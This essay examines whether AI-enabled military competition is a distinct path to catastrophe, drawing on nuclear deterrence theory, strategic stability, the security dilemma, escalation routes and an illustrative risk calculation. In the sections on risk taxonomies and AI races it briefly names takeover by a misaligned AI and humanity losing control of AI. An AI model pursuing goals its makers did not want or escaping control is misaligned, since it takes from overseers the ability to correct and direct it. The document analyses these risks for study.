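# AI-enabled military competition as a catastrophic risk, and whether mutual deterrence would limit it

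## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and what militaries use AI for

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets, steer drones and attack or defend computer networks, and the major powers compete to do these things faster. Some researchers think this competition could end in catastrophe even if no AI seizes power and no terrorist misuses one. They argue that states adopt faster systems for fear of falling behind, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and could lead to a war that nobody chose, possibly a nuclear one. Others answer that nuclear deterrence, human control of launch decisions and verifiable restraint would limit the danger. Both sides use concepts that strategists developed for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

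### How deterrence by retaliation works

Deterring an attack means convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear-armed states do this mainly by threatening to devastate the attacker in return, because they cannot reliably stop a large missile attack. The threat is credible only if, after absorbing a nuclear attack, the victim would still have enough working weapons to inflict unacceptable damage and leaders able to order their use. Strategists call this a second-strike capability.

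In the 1950s many Western commentators assumed that any state with nuclear weapons had this ability. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that deterrence depended on how many weapons would survive the enemy's best attack, and that there might be none. A journalist had remarked that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

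He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Most of the worry about AI concerns whether the force would survive the attack and receive the decision to retaliate.

A country's vulnerable nuclear forces also endanger its opponent. Wohlstetter wrote that if the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's retaliatory forces by firing first, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, whose only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. He raised the same objection to missiles based close to the enemy. If they could not survive an attack, they were useless for retaliation but could still be used in a surprise attack, so an opponent might well see them as preparation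 for a first strike.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asks whether fear alone could push two states into a war that neither wants. He gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each has a reason to shoot first if he thinks the other is about to shoot or expects him to shoot.

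Schelling then turned the story into a small model. Give continued peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack a value of *h*, being surprised a value of −*h*, and a war that both start at once a value of 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks although it has no good reason to, through madness, error or a hidden preference for war. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* on average, and striking first is worth (1 − *p*)*h*. Waiting is the better choice as long as *p* is smaller than 1 − *h*. (Schelling also allows for one's own side attacking by mistake, which does not alter the comparison.)

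Suppose *h* is 0.5. If there is a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so both sides wait. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2. One side now prefers to strike, the other can infer this, and both attack. Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear would increase the other's and gradually multiply the danger. That does not happen in this version of the game, because fear adds nothing to the original risk of an irrational attack until that risk passes the threshold, when war becomes certain.

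Nobody can measure *p* or *h* for real governments, and the model assumes that both sides prefer peace to victory, but it still helps clarify arguments about new weapons. A secure second-strike force lowers *h*, because a surprise attack no longer disarms the victim. Better means of finding hidden missiles would raise *h*, and unreliable warning systems would raise *p*. Schelling also concluded from the algebra that a state can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

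Schelling did not always recommend calm, however. *The Strategy of Conflict* also describes the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately lets a confrontation become harder to control so that the opponent will back down first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical history of these ideas, recounts a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, proposing that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to signal resolve and raise the shared risk rather than to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw the flaw in this. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and eventually one side would seek the advantage of a full first strike. American strategy drew on both Schelling's case for calm and his case for manipulating risk. States therefore try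 to prevent crises from getting out of control but also use that danger to pressure each other, which matters for any claim that they will avoid using AI for safety's sake.

### Strategic stability and its two parts

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted nearly the same definition in a joint statement in June 1990 (Troitskiy, 2021). Officials have also used the term to mean the absence of any war between nuclear powers, or good relations in general, which has caused much confusion.

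Analysts usually split the concept in two. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines both parts narrowly. A crisis is stable if neither side sees a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. An arms race is stable, in the sense that nobody has cause to run it, if neither side sees a reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that the other would gain by going first in some future crisis. For Acton these are one phenomenon at different speeds. A government that fears for its forces will do whatever the available time allows:

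| Time needed | Possible response | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Use nuclear weapons first | None so far, though Soviet planners in the 1960s prepared only for pre-emption |
| Hours or days | Raise alert levels, disperse forces | China in October 1969, when its defence minister feared a Soviet nuclear attack |
| Months or years | Move existing weapons | Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, after Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan |
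| Years | Build more or different weapons | The build-up of long-range Soviet forces that Khrushchev authorised in 1962 |

The Cuban case shows how arms-race instability can lead to crisis instability. Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba partly to make up for a weakness, and this brought on the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. It is an example of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

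Acton also argues that Cold War modellers focused on what they could measure, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness, and left out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication, all of which affect whether a leader strikes first for fear of being attacked. He thinks such fear is most likely to lead to a limited nuclear strike meant to frighten the opponent into stopping. An all-out attempt to disarm the other side is less likely, because only Russia comes close to being able to disarm the United States.

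Critics have long found the idea of crisis stability too mechanical. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, rejected the belief that states attack each other mainly because they misread each other's intentions. Acton grants that politics causes wars. He claims only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, it is much better if nobody also feels rushed into firing. That seems right, but it also limits the case against military AI, because a technology that weakens crisis stability worsens crises that have other causes.

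### Military AI by function

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides military AI into three groups: AI within nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which states decide on and order nuclear use), AI in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and all other military AI. The main fear about AI inside the nuclear system is an accident, either a false alarm that someone believes or a weapon that malfunctions. The main fear about AI outside it is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act crosses a line that side did not know about or did not mean to cross.

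A machine-learning system for nuclear early warning could in principle recognise a missile launch in satellite and radar data sooner than a human analyst. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated data, since there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, and that an enemy or a third party might hack or fool it. He also doubts that many governments would give early warning over to AI, because militaries test their systems rigorously, leaders dislike limits on their choices, and a state that trusts its second-strike capability gains little from a few extra minutes of warning. By his reasoning, the states most likely to do so are those that fear losing their forces in a first strike. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports a working assumption that AI in nuclear command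 and control is currently used mostly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

Conventional forces usually conduct *surveillance*, but they can direct it at nuclear forces. Drones can follow mobile missile launchers on land. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, can detect passing submarines, and software can merge the feeds quickly enough to track a target in near real time. Whether this could expose a retaliatory force is a separate and contested question, but a government may worry about it well before it is settled.

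*Decision-support systems* analyse information and recommend targets or actions to a human who decides. SIPRI divides them into descriptive systems, which organise what is known, predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems, which propose a course of action. Commanders use them chiefly for conventional war, but they can affect nuclear decisions indirectly by shaping leaders' understanding of events. SIPRI's researchers expect such software to do well at puzzles, such as where a missile will land, and badly at mysteries, such as what an opposing leader intends. Mistakes of this kind matter most where leaders have the least time, in states with a launch-on-warning posture, which can fire after detecting an attack but before it lands. Russia and the United States have that option, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and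 Korda count on high alert. China and India have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, a safeguard that slows any launch, but Kristensen and Korda think both countries may now occasionally keep some warheads ready to fire.

*Autonomous weapon systems*, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, belong mostly to conventional war as well. One exception is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously when deployed. By contrast, the general in charge of the US Air Force's bomber and missile forces said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board the B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Conventional drones can also hit nuclear targets. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear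 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response.

*Cyber operations* are the hardest to classify as conventional or nuclear, because an intruder in a military network may not know everything the network does. Many systems serve both purposes, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated attack on a space system to win a conventional fight. If that system also supports the victim's nuclear forces, the victim may respond as if the attack were meant to disable its deterrent.

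### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe human control over such systems by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

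With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person can only stop it. The American Patriot air-defence battery works this way in its automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles unless the operator calls it off. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area, looks for enemy radar signals and dives on their source.

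The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead. By most of the accounts that Horowitz reviews, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. The system would have determined when to retaliate, but people would still have carried out the launch. Historians disagree about the details and about whether Perimeter ever became fully operational.

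By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep humans in control of nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. These promises cover only the launch decision, so states remain free to automate surveillance, targeting and cyber operations in a conventional war. It is also unclear whether having a person in the loop makes much difference under pressure.

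### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* recounts. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the central limits while the two sides negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In May the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this to disputes among a few states,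 including Iran and the United States. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Having three parties is itself a difficulty. Wohlstetter and Schelling wrote about two opponents, and Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be extended to three nuclear "peers". China is not yet a peer in warhead numbers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 620, against perhaps 4,400 in Russia's usable stockpile. But China's arsenal is growing, and American officials already worry that their own may be too small. If Washington builds enough to deter Russia and China together, each will face a larger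 American force than would be needed to deter it alone.

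## What would make this a distinct path to catastrophe

Expired treaties and a three-way nuclear rivalry would be dangerous even if no army used AI. Anyone who regards military AI as a separate path to catastrophe therefore has to show what it adds. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, gives a recent version of the case, which rests on five premises:

| | Premise | Questions that test it |
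|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival states adopt military AI under competitive pressure, before they know it is safe | Why would a government field a system it does not trust? |
| 2 | Adoption shortens decisions and removes human checks | How much faster have targeting and decisions become? Does a human in the loop still catch errors under pressure? |
| 3 | Faster decisions and fewer checks make escalation likelier | How do AI advisers behave in simulated crises? Could AI make a disarming first strike possible, or make it look possible? |
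| 4 | Escalation can reach a catastrophic scale | Would nuclear deterrence keep an AI-enabled war limited? |
| 5 | Existing restraints do not fully offset the added risk | Would threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme hold it back? Could states verify limits on military AI? |

The conclusion depends on all five steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the whole chain. For example, proof that AI picks targets faster is not evidence that faster targeting leads to escalation.

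### The best objection to each premise

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has said that the United States would probably turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, cite him as an official who knows these systems are prone to accidents but might feel unable to do without them. If every government reasons this way, the result is a security dilemma. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. That is fair, but the premise requires competition only in a few military uses. A stronger objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military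 Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, expected the early uses to be fairly mundane, such as logistics and maintenance, and thought that embarrassing failures might reduce enthusiasm for other uses. Three years later, Garcia describes decision-support systems as already active in military missions, which somewhat weakens this objection.

Garcia argues that AI shortens military decisions because when one side processes information faster, the other has to keep up, and commanders then act on a recommendation when they would once have waited for a detailed analysis. But software that sorts intelligence in minutes could also give a leader more time to think. The outcome depends on whether a military uses the time it saves to deliberate or to act sooner.

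Even writers who worry about escalation concede that AI might reduce it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that very advanced AI could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements and avoid some of the emotional errors that people make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar point about AI advice to military leaders. We cannot tell from argument alone whether AI would raise or lower the risk of escalation overall.

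Whether escalation can reach a catastrophic scale depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths, across several regions and within a few years at most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it at 100 million. Both world wars passed the lower threshold, mostly with conventional weapons, but neither reached the higher one, so escalation would almost certainly have to become nuclear to meet the higher definition.

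A nuclear war could kill enough people to be a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once fallout on neighbouring countries was included. Famine might kill more. Some climate scientists estimate that smoke from a hundred bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 per cent for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though others dispute the models. The premises support a catastrophe, but extinction is a much stronger claim and would need further argument. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives the death of more than 90 per cent of its members,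 and a RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy.

Garcia finds that the existing principles on military AI are voluntary, carry no penalties and leave gaps between forums. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody has a method to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that escalate catastrophically. But the most important restraint is nuclear deterrence, which has survived decades of crises and false alarms, and a critic can reasonably ask why AI would break it. Rivals have also agreed to limit destabilising weapons before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, although the United States later withdrew from it.

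### How it differs from misalignment and terrorism

AI-enabled military competition could lead to catastrophe even if engineers learned to make every AI system do exactly what its operators intend. That would prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not want. But two governments could still order their systems to find each other's missiles, and each could still fear the other's next move.

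Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of obedient AI to dominate the world, a preventive war to stop a rival from building advanced AI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI under competitive pressure. They argue that solving alignment would by itself remove only the first. They consider the five risks largely independent, but acknowledge that all of them would require large advances in AI.

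If no terrorist could ever get hold of AI, the danger would also change little, because this argument is about governments using AI, many of which believe they are acting defensively. If nuclear weapons disappeared, however, most of the danger would too, at least on the 100-million definition. By this test, the path is clearly distinct from misalignment and terrorism, but much less clearly distinct from the nuclear war that people have feared since the 1950s.

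Zwetsloot and Dafoe call risks structural when the harm comes from how a technology changes people's incentives, without anyone misusing it or anything malfunctioning. Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914, which worked as intended. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and many historians think this helped to start or widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions, though others dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that punishing a reckless individual or improving an engineer's work does little about such a risk, because whoever held the job next would face the same pressure. They think several parties need to change their behaviour together.

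*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important, the category has vague boundaries and overlaps with accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example, a fatal crash in 2018, shows this overlap. An Uber self-driving car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, and a false alarm in a rushed early-warning system would be one too.

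Classifications of AI risk place military competition under different headings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several. One has a category for an "AI race", another has one for "state weaponization", and others use the broader heading of systemic risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) separates AI races from malicious use, organisational failure and rogue AI. But its summary stresses that a race could lead people to hand over decisions to AI until they lose power, which is a different outcome from nuclear war.

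### Could drone swarms do it without nuclear weapons?

AI would be a new cause of catastrophe in the fullest sense if it allowed someone to kill millions without a nuclear weapon. Maas and colleagues examine the main way this might happen, an attack by swarms of autonomous drones.

Maas and colleagues start from an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a small anti-personnel drone might cost $100. If half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the price, 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and about $40 million. A million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, roughly the cost of eight American Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which could do far more damage. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but that some states might still find them easier to obtain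 because they need no fissile material.

Producing enough drones is another barrier. In 2019, the defence publisher Janes forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone, so a catastrophic swarm might be feasible if a state could convert that whole industry to military production. Very small drones would be easier to make in large numbers, but they lack the range, power and payload to kill reliably. Terrorists would also have to prepare an attack on this scale without anyone noticing.

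Maas and colleagues judge that swarms are unlikely to reach their threshold of one million deaths in the near future. Their argument about production now looks like the weakest part of their case, because it relies on a forecast made before the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both armies use small attack drones in very large numbers. The better reason for doubt is that a state willing to kill millions of people probably already has more destructive weapons. Maas and colleagues quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm might match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons. They leave two cases for further research: drones that carry chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and governments that use autonomous weapons for repression or genocide.

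### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than swarms. They describe six ways in which it could lead to nuclear use:

- A state could let AI authorise a launch, or draw up target lists without human supervision. Few governments seem interested, and images of targets such as mobile launchers may be too scarce to train a reliable system.
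- AI could speed up a conflict so that leaders decide in a hurry. A mistaken belief about what the enemy's AI can do might have the same effect, even if the enemy has not deployed it.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces merely depend on, such as power grids, intelligence databases or the vehicles that move warheads.
- Disinformation made with AI could corrupt what leaders know. A third party might use it to provoke a nuclear war between two others, which specialists call catalytic escalation.
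- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command and control, or into a conventional network entangled with it.
- AI in other military roles could make nuclear forces look vulnerable. A navy might send autonomous drones to follow an enemy's missile submarines purely to monitor them, and the enemy might take the drones for scouts ahead of a first strike.

Only the first of these six routes gives AI any part in deciding to launch or in choosing nuclear targets. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had already argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, and the other five routes are versions of that idea. All six are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is.

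They do list conditions that would make the routes more or less dangerous, including how quickly a state's forces can fire, how old and vulnerable its command systems are, and whether rivals talk to each other. The same AI system could therefore be fairly harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons at sea, and their command systems support no conventional operations, so an intrusion into a conventional British network is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack on the deterrent. China's land- and sea-based forces are dual-use, which makes that mistake easier.

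### What an AI race adds to the danger of war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are concerned with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean autonomous systems at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They see three ways AI development could undermine nuclear deterrence.

Military AI could lead to catastrophe in three ways. First, autonomous weapons could do so much harm, without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, that the victim threatens military force to stop it. They might also destroy command centres or nuclear weapons before the victim can respond. Second, there is the familiar worry that AI will expose hidden missiles and submarines. Even a mistaken belief that it can do so might lead governments to act on increasingly ambiguous warnings. Third, AI advice could push leaders towards war because the system is biased, an enemy has manipulated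 it, or events move too fast for leaders to use a hotline. Some argue that a race would make all three worse because it increases tension and leaves less time to negotiate.

The evidence for these mechanisms is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on one simulation study for the effects of AI advice, and in discussing the search for submarines they describe what AI may do rather than what any navy has achieved. The mechanisms still give states some reason not to race, since even a state that went on to win the race to AGI would be exposed to nuclear war along the way.

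Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, separate the dangers more sharply. A race could leave a country behind its rival, start a war, or cause humanity to lose control of the AI. They call the first two "new versions of old concerns" in international relations and regard loss of control as the new danger.

Some of the proposed reasons for expecting war have nothing to do with speed. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't count AI that way, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two rivals could therefore disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. Either problem could lead to war even if leaders had plenty of time to decide, so shrinking decision time is only part of the danger.

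A government might also attack because it expects a rival's AI to give that rival lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely at present, because most policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make states quick to fire in a crisis, and that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

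Their discussion contains a good reason to treat war and loss of control as separate risks. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence have less reason to attack a rival over it, but they are also less likely to guard against an AI that escapes control. Persuading them that superintelligence is real could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of war.

### A new cause or a multiplier?

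Most of the literature treats military AI as something that makes existing dangers worse. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could raise the probability of a first strike if it became military and grew out of control. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly think that AI usually creates no new way for smaller wars to draw in the great powers. Instead, it increases the pressure to escalate and weakens existing restraints, such as a patron's ability to restrain an ally or to deny involvement. They make an exception for the use of smaller wars to test AI weapons, which could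 speed up an arms race that would not exist without AI.

A preventive war over AGI would be another exception, because AI would be the reason for the war even if the armies fought with familiar weapons. With these exceptions, "multiplier" seems the right description. Adding a figure for "war caused by AI" to an existing estimate for nuclear war may therefore count some of the same wars twice. AI's contribution also depends on the existing danger, so a person who thinks nuclear war extremely unlikely should worry less about military AI too, unless the multiplier is very large. And governments can counteract a multiplier without restricting AI, for instance by having fewer crises or making their missiles harder to destroy.

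None of this makes the danger small. If AI doubled the risk of nuclear war, half of the resulting risk would be due to AI.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that nuclear powers have one serious crisis every five years, or 0.2 a year, and that each crisis has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war. Multiplying these numbers gives a yearly risk *p* of 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. (Strictly, the product is the expected number of wars per year, but the difference is negligible for values this small.) The chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

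| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 crises a year, 1 per cent escalate | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Either factor doubles | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| Both factors double | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.1% |

AI would raise the risk by the same amount whether it doubled the number of crises or the chance that each one escalates. If it doubled the chance of escalation but halved the number of crises, the risk would stay the same. A temporary increase matters less. If AI doubled the yearly risk for ten years and militaries then learned to manage it, the 50-year risk would be 11.3 per cent.

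In this example, a 1 per cent chance of escalation means that 99 crises in 100 end without nuclear war. If AI reduced that number to 98, the yearly risk would double. One of Kempkey and colleagues' models includes the same effect. It multiplies the chance of escalation by one minus the rate at which states succeed in de-escalating, so when that rate is already high, a small drop has a large effect on the risk.

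We could hardly detect such a change from the historical record. With a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war is about 85 per cent, and with twice that risk it is still about 73 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and several more years without one while militaries use AI would be weak evidence that this use is safe. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a great-power war during the Cold War to the constant and sometimes barely successful management of a high risk.

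Real crises do not arrive at a steady rate, and each one changes the next. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and it probably made later crises safer. The number of crises and the danger in each can also affect each other. If leaders come to believe that any clash between AI-equipped forces will escalate quickly, they may take more care to avoid one, and having fewer crises would partly offset the greater danger in each. But they may instead strike early in the crises that do occur, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack.

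## Why rivals might adopt unsafe military AI

Governments might field military AI before they know it is safe, even though no general wants a weapon that fails in battle or attacks the wrong target. The usual explanation is that they fear a rival will field it first. Political scientists described this kind of fear long before anyone applied the idea to software.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked why states that are all satisfied with the status quo can still end up arming against each other. He started from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts his companions will chase the rabbit anyway, and if he voices his doubts, the others have more reason to do the same.

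Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters in a stag hunt, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state's defences can threaten other states, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. He was right about the German fleet, but like many of his colleagues he overlooked how threatening the British fleet looked to Germany.

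Planners can fail to consider mutual restraint. In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, and be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built railways, both would waste money but be no less safe than before. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

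The dilemma gets worse when officials assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's objections as proof of hostile plans. The opposite mistake can also be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

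For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence, and whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining the two gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure. Most of history looks like this. |
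| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently and get some warning. | Doubly stable |

Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence overall, but it does seem to push states towards a situation where they cannot read each other's intentions from their forces. This is partly because, as Rendall and colleagues describe, governments cannot count AI as they count missiles. Jervis thought that the level of military spending would still be a useful clue when weapons revealed little. AI makes this clue weaker because the same data centre can run a shopping website and analyse military targets.

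Software can also change without any outward sign. Jervis expected peaceful states to get advance warning of an attack because offensive weapons usually take a long time to build and are hard to hide. But an overnight software update could let a fleet of surveillance drones identify mobile missile launchers, and the drones would look the same in satellite photographs.

Finally, offensive and defensive uses look alike. Jervis's clearest examples of purely defensive weapons, such as forts and fixed guns, cannot move, and software has no equivalent of being fixed to the ground. A program that finds flaws in computer networks can help a military repair its own or break into someone else's. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga made the same complaint about ordinary arms in the interwar disarmament talks, saying that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are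 looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred line does not mean there are no clear cases. That holds for AI too, since a short-range gun that shoots down incoming drones over a city threatens a neighbour very little, however advanced its software.

Jervis also gives a reason to expect less panic between nuclear powers. He argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by a state's fear of what will happen if it holds back and its rival does not. A country that cannot be destroyed by surprise has time to wait and see. A secure second-strike capability gives nuclear powers that time, so neither side has to match every purchase the other makes. If he is right, the United States and China should each be able to tolerate the other's lead in battlefield AI, as long as it does not threaten their own nuclear deterrent. But both countries also have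 interests beyond their borders, and retaliation against cities is a poor way to protect those.

### Racing and restraint as a game

A simple game helps show when this fear leads to unsafe adoption. Two states each decide whether to hold back until they have tested their military AI properly, or to race and field it early. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the case for racing to AGI, and they warn against reading much into them beyond their order.

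If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

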